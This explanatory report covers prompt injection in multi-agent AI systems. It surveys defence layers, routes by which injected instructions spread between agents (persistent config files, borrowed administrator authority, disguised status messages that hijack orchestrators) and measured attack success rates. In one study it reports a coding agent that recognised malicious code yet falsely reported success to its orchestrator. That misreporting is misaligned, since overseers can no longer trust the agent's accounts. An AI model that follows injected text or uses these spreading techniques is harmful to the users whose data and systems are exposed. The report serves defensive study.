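# Layered Defence Against Prompt Injection in Multi-Agent AI Systems

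## Prompt injection, multi-agent systems and the four layers of defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone plants text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if its user or operator had written it. The name dates from 2022, when most models only answered questions and a successful attack usually produced a silly or misleading answer. Companies have since connected models to email, internal files, payment systems and one another, so an injected instruction can now make a model leak a document, delete a record or move money. No known method stops every attack, so developers layer several imperfect ones, a practice security engineers call defence in depth. These layers have more to protect when several AI agents share the work.

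### From a language model to a system of agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds that token to the passage, and repeats. Further training makes the continuations useful, so that the model tends to answer questions and follow instructions. Everything the model is given for a run, from the operator's standing instructions to the user's latest question, is in one long passage called the context.

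A model on its own can only produce text. Simon Willison's collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025), explain how developers get it to act. The developer instructs the model to write a line in a fixed format whenever it needs a tool, such as a search of the user's email. Ordinary code detects that line, runs the search, and puts the results into the next prompt. This process is a tool call, and an agent is a model running in a loop of tool calls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, and calls the software that runs it the harness.

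Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. When the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent asks whether it should look up the company's expense policy, reads it and carries on. No programmer scripted that response. Agents are useful because they can adapt in this way, but it also means that text they come across, such as a rejection notice or a policy document, helps determine what they do next.

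A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. Reid and colleagues count a message, a structured request between programs, or a file system that both agents read and write as a channel for this. In one increasingly common arrangement, an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the orchestrator calls a sub-agent exactly as it would call a search tool, and the sub-agent treats the orchestrator as its user. In the paper's example, a user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. One sub-agent queries the applicant database and another sends the message, so an instruction hidden in the database can reach the second sub-agent even though it never opened the database.

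Planned multi-agent systems were still fairly rare in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had plenty of agents but seldom deliberately connected them across business functions. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Different employees' agents could also interact through a shared document or calendar without anyone planning it.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

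An agent's context holds text from sources with very different authority. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, points out that conventional programs receive different inputs through separate channels, whereas an agent keeps the operator's orders, the user's request and every tool result in a single context, separated only by textual markers. Developers train models to use these markers to prioritise the operator over the user and to treat web pages as information rather than instructions. This works only if the model keeps track of which marker each passage came under. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker largely by the style of the text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's internal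 confusion about the speaker was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Database engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the structure of the command first, leaving blanks for the visitor's input, and supplies that input separately. The database parses the command before it handles the input, so nothing in the input can become part of the command.

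Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, group SQL injection with older flaws such as the buffer overflow, where an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program. Engineers fixed these flaws by changing the structure so that input could no longer act as a command, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

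The cure for SQL injection depends on SQL having a grammar, which lets a parser decide whether each character belongs to the command or to a value. In English, the same words can be an order in one place and a quotation in another, as with "Send the invoice to accounts", and a language model has no component that separates the two as a parser does. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only ever a next token. Developers can train the model to respect a boundary between instructions and data, or mark the data more visibly, but the underlying technology still lacks that distinction. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that neither prompting nor additional training reliably produces the separation.

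David C considers the SQL comparison dangerous because it leads security professionals to expect an equivalent cure. He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises owners to limit the likelihood and damage of an attack, and not to use a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Narisetty and colleagues keep the SQL comparison and draw almost the same practical lesson, that the separation has to come from software outside the model. The two works disagree mostly about how to teach the problem. Neither proves that every future model must have the flaw, and David C says only that there is a good chance a full cure will never come.

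### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the user types the malicious text into the system. In indirect injection, an outsider hides it in something the system will read while working. David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide text in their CV that instructs the model to approve them, without having access to the tool. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 concern direct injection and 20 concern indirect injection. Most of the work on agents concerns indirect injection.

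Indirect injection does not require an attacker. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that someone built on the documentation for his software. When its builder asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a self-described witty gerbil. The release notes included a sample prompt asking for that persona. The search step had retrieved the sample as relevant text, and the model followed it.

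People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model past the safety rules its developer trained into it, for instance to obtain help with a crime. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has mixed trusted text with untrusted text. The difference matters when buying a defence, because a filter trained on jailbreaks looks for harmful requests. It can miss an injected request to forward the latest sales figures to a certain address, which contains nothing harmful and is illegitimate only because of who wrote it.

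Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many applications keep some of their safety rules in the operator's prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat a model used to detect injections. The overlap is greatest for direct injection, because the user is the attacker. Most research on agents excludes that case and treats the user's own words as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues also make this assumption but note that it fails when a user pastes in text that a stranger wrote.

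### The four layers

A defence can act on how the model reads the text, what an agent may do, what agents share, or the people and organisations responsible. These four layers are easiest to tell apart by what each can observe and change.

| Layer | What it can observe | What it can change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The text a model reads and writes, and sometimes its internal activity | How readily the model follows injected text, and which passages a screening model flags | Training a model to rank its sources; classifiers |
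| Agent | One agent's proposed tool calls and the data going into them | Which calls go through, with what data, and when a person must approve | Narrow permissions; data-flow tracking; approval steps |
| Platform | The identities, messages, shared memory and logs of many agents | Which agents may connect, what they may send, and what record travels with it | Registries; authenticated messages; gateways |
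| Governance | Test results, incident reports, contracts and audits | Who may deploy a system, what they must test and disclose, and who answers for failures | Standards; reporting duties; procurement rules |

Each layer of defence can observe only part of an attack. A model can read a message, but the wording does not establish who wrote it. Software around a sub-agent can check every call the sub-agent makes, but may still mistake a poisoned request for a legitimate one because it came from the orchestrator. A platform can confirm that the orchestrator sent the request, but this does not show which web page the orchestrator had been reading. Regulators and auditors see none of this while it happens, though they can compel a company to keep logs that would show it afterwards.

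Some defences don't fit neatly into one layer. A classifier that screens messages between agents resembles a platform-layer defence because it sits on shared infrastructure, sees traffic from every agent and can hold back any message. But its verdict is a learned judgement about text, so text written to fool another model may also fool the classifier. Narisetty and colleagues, following guidance from the software-security foundation OWASP, note that a screening model is open to injection.

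Treating the device as two defences resolves the difficulty. The gateway, which forces all messages through one point and can stop them there, belongs to the platform layer. The classifier, which decides which messages to stop, belongs to the model layer. By contrast, a gateway that rejects any message without a valid digital signature does not judge wording, so clever wording cannot get past it. The distinction matters because a company that trains its model against injection and then adds a message classifier may think it has two layers of defence, when both measures belong to the model layer. The classifier may still catch attacks that the trained model misses, but that needs testing.

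Other authors cut the field differently, and screening models are where they part ways most visibly:

- Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose subject is extending to several agents a design called CaMeL that fixes an agent's plan before untrusted data can influence it, speak of model-level, input-level and system-level defences. A filter on incoming text falls under input.
- Wang and colleagues have text, model and execution levels. They put classifiers at the text level, apart from training.
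- Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the model, system guardrails, the harness and tools. Classifiers count as system guardrails, but the brief separates "probabilistic" controls like these from deterministic ones, whose rules hold regardless of what the model has read.
- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides controls into model, architecture and infrastructure. Its architecture level has a single entry for monitors that veto an agent's actions, whether the monitor is a second model or a set of rules.

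Anthropic's four parts (model, harness, tools and environment) describe what an agent consists of more than how to defend it. Each of these schemes suits its purpose. The last two bullets show why the choice matters, since a fixed rule and a second model can occupy the same place in a system and fail for entirely different reasons. None of the schemes gives governance its own layer, although the Forum and Anthropic both stress that developers, deployers and users share responsibility. This omission becomes a problem in multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to apply each control, and when agents from different organisations interact, often no single organisation is.

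### How researchers measure a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of the hundred would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The lower observed rate suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some test situations and kept failing in others. Both 4.7% and 63.0% are accurate measures of how often injection works on this model, but the 63.0% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

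Whether the attacker can adapt to the defence matters even more. A fixed test runs attacks chosen in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence, watches what it lets through, and revises. In 2025 Milad Nasr and 13 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking. Willison reproduces the results. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, let through 28% of fixed attacks and 99% of adaptive ones. The figures were 0% and 90% for the filter Model Armor, and 0% and 71% for the best performer, another filter called PIGuard. The team also ran a contest with a $20,000 prize fund, in which 500 people between them beat every defence they faced.

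Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to generate attacks, yet papers proposing defences still use mainly hand-written templates for testing.

The effort behind "adaptive" attacks also varies widely. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against explicit rules. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they had adapted to it by hand succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they used one small model and one attack template, and they call the result a single small-scale data point. Tests like these can prove that a defence has a hole, but a low success rate doesn't prove that it has none, because a different attacker, or one who tried harder, might find one.

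A defence can also reduce the attack success rate to zero by blocking everything. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress what the agent reads, but fail on tasks where the agent is supposed to act on what it reads, such as following the settings in a configuration file. Evaluations therefore need to report the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes alongside the attack success rate.

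To decide where the next defence should go, a designer has to know what each layer cannot stop even when it works as intended, which neither figure shows.

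## How an injected instruction spreads from one agent to others

A filter at the outer edge of a multi-agent system can check every web page, email and document as it comes in, but an injected instruction that gets past it once can keep spreading through channels the filter does not cover. The instruction may reach agents with more powerful tools, or remain in a file until the next session.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) examines 36 prominent incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026, breaking each into stages as analysts do with conventional malware. It identifies seven possible stages: getting text into a model's context, overriding the model's safety rules, surveying the system, surviving past the session, taking further orders from outside, moving to other agents or programs, and doing the final damage. The three cases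 from 2023 went through only two or three stages, and none spread. Of all 36 cases, 11 spread, though four of those only used an agent's existing permissions to reach other software. The abstract gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as at least 21, while the introduction gives 15; the paper's table of cases supports the higher figure. Because the paper covers prominent cases, the trend towards more stages is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

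Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on multi-agent security in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a structured review). They classified attacks by where information, stored state or authority passes from one agent to another. The routes that matter most for prompt injection are messages, stored files, delegated authority, the orchestrator's choice of agents, and group decisions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) uses a finer division, testing 14 routes on one six-agent system.

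### Messages between agents

As in the earlier job applicant example, an agent that reads an injection may repeat it to a second agent, which receives it as a message from a fellow agent. The filter at the system's edge does not check this message, because the first agent wrote it inside the system. Even a filter that recorded the original page might not match the message to that page, since agents reword and shorten what they pass on.

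In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) measured this route on chains of agents in which only the first handled outside documents and the rest planned, summarised or edited. One version of their injection made the first agent pass an order to the next. The other also made each agent pass on a copy of the whole injection, as a computer virus copies itself.

When every agent could see the full message history, both the simpler and the self-copying versions of the injection spread. The simpler version was slightly better at stealing data through longer chains, probably because copying gave each agent more to get right. Showing agents only part of the history slowed the injection but did not contain it. The simpler version had trouble getting past two agents, while the self-copying version kept spreading with a success rate about 20% lower than under full sharing. The data theft needed at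 least three agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to run the code that sent them out.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town in which agents held conversations in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the injection reached everyone in a town of ten in 4.7 turns on average, and everyone in a town of twenty in 6.3. It spread this way only when the injected text inflated the score that agents used to decide which memories to recall. Otherwise, the number of affected agents soon fell to zero. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are long out of date, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The finding about memory remains more relevant, because the self-spreading instructions in the later studies all rely on some form of storage.

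### Memory and files that outlast the session

Many agents keep notes, task lists and standing instructions in files that software loads into their context at the start of each session. An injection that gets an agent to write to one of these files carries over into later sessions. When it takes effect, perhaps days later, a filter on external input won't catch it because the text comes from the agent's own workspace, where it has the same authority as the agent's settings.

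Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the route as an ordered sequence:

tainted write to a file → later reading of that file into the model's context → high-risk action

The order of the three steps matters because each is harmless by itself, and an ordinary permission system allows them all. For an agent, reading threatens integrity as well as secrecy, because what the model reads changes what it does next. Security engineers usually treat reading as a threat only to secrecy, and writing as the threat to integrity.

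Zha and Wang examined the source code of three agent frameworks and found 31 files or similar stores that an agent could write to and later load. They have not named the frameworks while the maintainers work on fixes. An injection spread from a single message through a chain of three agents on each framework, and also across frameworks. No human had to do anything after the first message, because scheduled tasks reloaded the affected files. Turning off messaging stopped the spread but left the injected text in place, while turning off file writing kept the text from persisting but did not stop the spread. Zha and Wang tested only two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both complied every time, and they have withheld many of the detailed measurements.

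In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a program that people run on their own computers to give a model access to files, system commands and messaging. OpenClaw agents can meet in group chats and on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A trial counted as a success only if the injected text reached the victim's configuration file, took effect after a restart, and then went out to another agent during ordinary conversation. The success rate was 63% across 2,250 trials with five models in use in early 2026, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, which made a large difference for some models. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 54% on the first attempt to 78% overall.

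Attacks also succeeded more often when the text arrived in a "skill", an add-on package from a community marketplace (82%), than in a direct message (55%) or a web page (51%). In a separate test, the text was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 infections.

Direct messages also became weaker as agents passed them on, because each agent reworded the text slightly and a firm instruction gradually became a suggestion. At each step along a chain, 74% of direct messages succeeded, compared with 96% of skills, which agents pass on as unchanged files. If those rates held constant, about 22% of message chains (0.74⁵) and 82% of skill chains (0.96⁵) would complete five steps.

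Restricting system commands, one of OpenClaw's built-in controls, stopped the final damage in every trial, but the injected text still ended up in the configuration file 75% of the time and spread to another agent 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call agents infected this way "asymptomatic carriers". Another built-in control, a sandbox that discards the agent's file changes when the session ends, stopped the spread completely, though it presumably also discards changes the user wanted. None of the 50 user configurations that the team found on GitHub had either control switched on.

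The paper also projects an epidemic across 40,000 agents. It starts by multiplying the number of other agents each one meets per cycle by the attack success rate. With five contacts and a 40% success rate, each agent carrying the instruction passes it to two more per cycle, and the projection ends with about 95% of agents affected. I would not rely on that figure, because nobody measured the five contacts and the model assumes that agents mix evenly.

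 The tests also left out ordinary chat traffic and watchful humans, and Zhang and colleagues themselves expect real spread to be slower.

### Borrowed authority

An injection becomes more powerful when it reaches an agent with permissions the attacker lacks. A clear case comes from the security firm AppOmni, which tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's commercial agents for handling office requests such as IT tickets. By default, agents deployed to the same channel join one team and can find and call on each other.

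Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up two ServiceNow agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted tickets and the other could read and edit records. He then created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket containing an injection. When the administrator asked the first agent to sort the ticket, it enlisted the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role or emailed data out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

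This attack crossed the boundary between two users' levels of authority. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, so every access check passed. The low-privileged user was allowed to file a ticket, and the administrator was allowed to edit records. No check covered who had written the text that prompted the edit, and the second agent received that text as an instruction from another agent. The agents had acted as a confused deputy, using the administrator's powers on behalf of someone who lacked them.

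ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of default settings. The AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Its main advice, however, is to change settings that ServiceNow already provides, so that powerful tools require a person's approval and agents are split into small teams.

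Zha and Wang got a similar result without a shared vendor platform. In their tests, a message from an agent limited to files and messaging led a more powerful agent to run system commands for the attacker.

### The orchestrator's routing

An orchestrator decides which agent to call next partly from operational information, such as status reports, error messages and progress notes. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that outside content can pass for this information. A sub-agent relays the content faithfully and the orchestrator changes its plan in response, so content that the system was meant to process as data now controls what it does.

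Researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. The user innocently asked the system to look at a web page, and the attack succeeded if the system ran a program giving an outsider control of the computer. Average success rates ranged from 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the program when the user asked for it directly, but the hijacked systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of trials.

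An edge filter has little to detect here. Many known injections tell the model to ignore its user, but the planted content need not do so, and each later step looks like a reasonable response to the one before. Yang and colleagues make the same point about a later set of hijacking tests, saying that the violation becomes clear only when someone traces both the origin of the request and the authority behind it through the whole run.

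In one unusual run, a coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote a version with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several others, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it.

Calling agents in a fixed order is evidently not enough to stop the attack if the agents still trust the messages they receive. When AutoGen called its agents in a set rotation instead of letting an orchestrator choose, the attack succeeded 58% of the time, the same rate as with AutoGen's most elaborate orchestrator.

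### Group decisions

Some systems have several agents vote, debate or review one another's work, expecting that a mistake by one will not fool the rest. This works only if the agents' errors are reasonably independent. Suppose each of five agents has a 20% chance of falling for a false claim. If they err independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five read the same poisoned page and either all believe the claim or all reject it, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the unanimous vote looks more convincing than a split one.

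The boundary is where separate opinions become a single decision. Checking each document or message at the edge can miss the problem because the fault may lie in the relation between them. Yang and colleagues cite work in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false conclusion. They also note that agents sharing a model, a prompt or a search tool can agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

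According to a classical result on unreliable computers, a group of *n* members can guarantee agreement despite *f* faulty ones only if *f* is less than *n*/3, so seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones but not three. This limit is awkward to apply to prompt injection because one document may corrupt any number of agents at once, and some systems create new agents as they run.

The evidence on this route is also less direct, because the typical attack in Yang and colleagues' review starts with an adversary who already controls a member of the group. An injection could provide that control, but a study that starts from this assumption does not test whether the injection would work.

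### Do these risks need more than one agent?

An attack on a multi-agent system might work just as well on one agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on July 2026 research into Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Because the assistant never checked that a click was real, another extension in the same browser could forge the user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. As with ServiceNow, the software accepted a request because of the channel it came through, but here there was no second agent.

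Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in an attack. The test is to remove the interaction and see what remains.

| Role of interaction | What happens without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from one agent | The attack works about as well | An agent obeys a malicious page whether or not it has colleagues |
| Amplified | The attack still works, but less often or with less damage | A poisoned file affects one agent instead of many |
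| Created by combination | The attack disappears | Harmless fragments become an instruction once agents combine them |
| Exists only between agents | There is nothing left to test | Members of a group collude in a vote |

Few studies of multi-agent systems also try the same attack on a single agent. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works devoted mainly to evaluating multi-agent security. Of these, 21 examined effects that were either inherited or amplified, so the same attack could have been tried on a single agent. Only six did this. The other 15 tested the attack only on a multi-agent system or compared one such system with another.

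Those 15 works show that the attacks succeed, but not whether having several agents made any difference. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of runs on a team. If it also succeeds 60% of the time against one agent with the same model, tools, permissions and planted text, working as a team has not changed the risk. If the single-agent figure is 20%, interaction has tripled the risk, and if it is 80%, the team is safer. Yang and colleagues note that interaction does not always make a system less secure. It could help by weakening direct messages, as happened in the AgentWorm tests.

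Triedman and colleagues' results have this gap. They ran their attack, the older templates and the direct requests only on multi-agent systems. The comparisons therefore show that the disguise mattered, but the attack might also have worked on a single agent with the same tools. The runs in which one agent refused and others carried on are better evidence that combining agents caused the effect, but there are only a few. The ServiceNow case is similar. One agent holding both tools might also have copied the confidential ticket, and AppOmni reports no rerun with the two agents in separate teams.

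Zhang and colleagues measured three steps by which an injected instruction spreads itself. Two of them, being written to a file and taking effect after a restart, happen inside one agent. Sandboxing each agent's files was enough to end the spread, so a defence applied to each agent separately can stop an attack that depends on many agents.

The right comparison for attacks with no single-agent equivalent keeps the same group of agents and changes one relation between them, for instance by cutting a channel. Of the 36 audited works that studied such effects, 12 made this kind of comparison. Yang and colleagues single out one study that split attacks into fragments and tested the fragments both separately and together, which isolated the effect of combining them. The audited works barely cover open systems, where unfamiliar agents come and go. Of the 44 works, 42 kept membership fixed, and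 the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator.

The missing comparisons would help a company decide where to spend its money. If most of the danger is inherited from the individual agents, better models and tighter permissions would remove most of it, and elaborate controls on messages between agents would add little. If interaction greatly amplifies the danger, much of it will remain even after each agent is secured separately. In both cases, an injection from outside can spread only after some agent has acted on it or passed it along, so the model's own ability to resist it is the natural first line of defence.

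## The model layer: training and filters that resist injected instructions

Defences at the model layer are meant to make a model ignore injected text, or to catch that text before the model acts on it. Developers train models to rank instructions by source and to resist known kinds of attack. They also mark untrusted text to set it apart, and use separate classifiers to check what a model reads and does. All of these methods sometimes fail, though the failure rate for the best models is now very small. The protection a small failure rate gives depends on how often attackers can try and how many agents read the injected text.

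### Ranking instructions by source

Markers divide a model's context into slots for the operator, the user and tool results. Developers train the model to rank these slots using sample conversations in which instructions from different slots conflict. Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page contains an order to send the user's booking history to an outside address. Training rewards the model for answering as it would have if the page had not contained that order. A model that disregarded every instruction outside the user's message would be safe but often useless, so other samples have to teach it to follow instructions in tool results when the user's request calls for it. For example, if a user asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on its download page, the agent should follow those steps even though they come from a tool result.

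The ranking fails when the model loses track of the slots, which Ye and colleagues found happens when injected text resembles the style of a more trusted speaker. It can also fail because the slot itself is misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released that September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection evaluation in the card. But it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts.

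Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post about this finding, gives the example of an employee who pastes in a donor's email or a grant application and asks for a summary. The pasted text arrives inside the user's message, without the marker that identifies a tool result as external, so the model can distinguish the request from the material only by the wording. Anthropic reported the regression in the card's opening summary, but Digital Matters found no figure for its size.

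This weakness could matter a good deal in multi-agent systems. When an orchestrator copies part of a web page into a request, the copied words go into the sub-agent's user slot. Anthropic's finding is about people pasting text, and extending it to requests between agents is an inference, but the sub-agent also has only the wording to tell the request from the copied material.

### Training on attacks

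Ranking determines which source a model should follow when sources conflict, and adversarial training gives the model practice against people or programs that try to hide the conflict. Developers collect attacks, run them against the model, and train on the cases where it failed. In one common form, they show the model a poisoned input with two possible replies, one that completes the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and train it to prefer the first. Attackers then look for something that works on the improved model, and developers repeat the process.

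Public contests have become one source of example attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs competitions with several leading developers and gives each developer the attacks that participants tried on its models.

A model trained this way becomes good at resisting attacks like those it has seen, so a high score on an old benchmark may reflect a general ability to spot injections, or mainly familiarity with that benchmark's kind of attack. Anthropic therefore runs its browser tests in environments that it keeps out of training. It has also stopped reporting one Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

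Specialised training has not made any model immune to injection. Participants in Gray Swan's most recent published competition broke every model in it, including SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking changes the input without changing the model. In the simplest form, software puts a delimiter at each end of an untrusted passage and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Stronger versions alter the whole passage, for instance by inserting an unusual character between words, so that no part of it can be mistaken for ordinary text. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft using it with hardened system prompts and a screening product named Prompt Shields.

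Marking takes little effort to add and requires no retraining. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, recommends it for the pasted-text problem. An application that knows which text the user typed and which they pasted can label each part, restoring some of the information that the slot doesn't carry.

However, a label only helps if the model takes it into account, and in the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past spotlighting almost every time. Labels can also be lost when one agent summarises a marked page for another, because the summary is new text and carries no mark unless software adds one.

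### Screening with classifiers

A classifier is a separate model, or a detector attached to the main model, that labels text rather than responding to it. It can screen inputs, such as a web page, or outputs, such as a command the agent is about to run.

Anthropic uses both training and filters. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes "probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything resembling an injected instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

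Early screening added little protection. Anthropic reported browser-agent tests of Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model of late 2025, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 7.6% with the safeguards then in place. A new set of safeguards reduced the rate to 1.4%. By July 2026, safeguards made a much larger difference. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8, released that May, attackers hijacked the model in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. At least one attempt worked in 81 of 129 test scenarios without safeguards, and in only one with auto mode.

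Results were more mixed in coding tests. Probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but barely changed it, from 0.45% to 0.41%, for Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers to approved organisations. With probes, attackers succeeded at least once against Mythos 5 in 11 of 40 scenarios, up from 8 without them. That increase is probably chance, because few attempts succeeded in either case, but the test gives little reason to think the probes helped this model.

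A classifier also has to avoid stopping legitimate work. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean results. It will then raise about a hundred false alarms for each real attack. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce these false alarms also lets more attacks through.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. A disguise that works on one need not work on the other, but their errors may still be related. An attacker could ask for something so ordinary that both the incoming text and the resulting action look harmless.

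### The March 2026 competition

Gray Swan's competition tested attacks of roughly this kind. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

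Participants competed in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents using tools such as shopping or healthcare software, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents operating a screen, mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the participant controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a code comment. The harmful action was always part of the kind of work the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

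To win, a participant usually also had to hide the attack from the user. A second model judged whether the agent's final reply gave any sign that something had gone wrong. If it gave none, a user who read only that reply would have accepted the outcome. Most agent software also logs tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

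Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in real life. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that an outsider normally lacks. But they had only one turn per conversation, so they could not adjust to the agent's reply within it. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, to be fair to those without it.

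Several of the contest's findings are likely to hold for later models. More capable models were only slightly more robust, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model, was the easiest to hijack. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a test with less skilled attackers could make any model look much safer. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate across more than a quarter of a million attempts.

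### Results for newer models

Gray Swan later built a harder benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked against a range of models. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts has a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the chance against Opus 5 is 0.2%.

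Models from other companies did much worse. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best of them, and 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna, respectively). These companies have since released newer models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals through public services that may have included some, which if anything favours the rivals. The attacks are also a fixed set that nobody adapted to Opus 5, which is a more important limitation.

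Anthropic's other tests more closely simulate an adaptive attacker. Every figure in the table is for a model using extended reasoning, and only the last column includes added safeguards. The benchmark column gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while the other columns give the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
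|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
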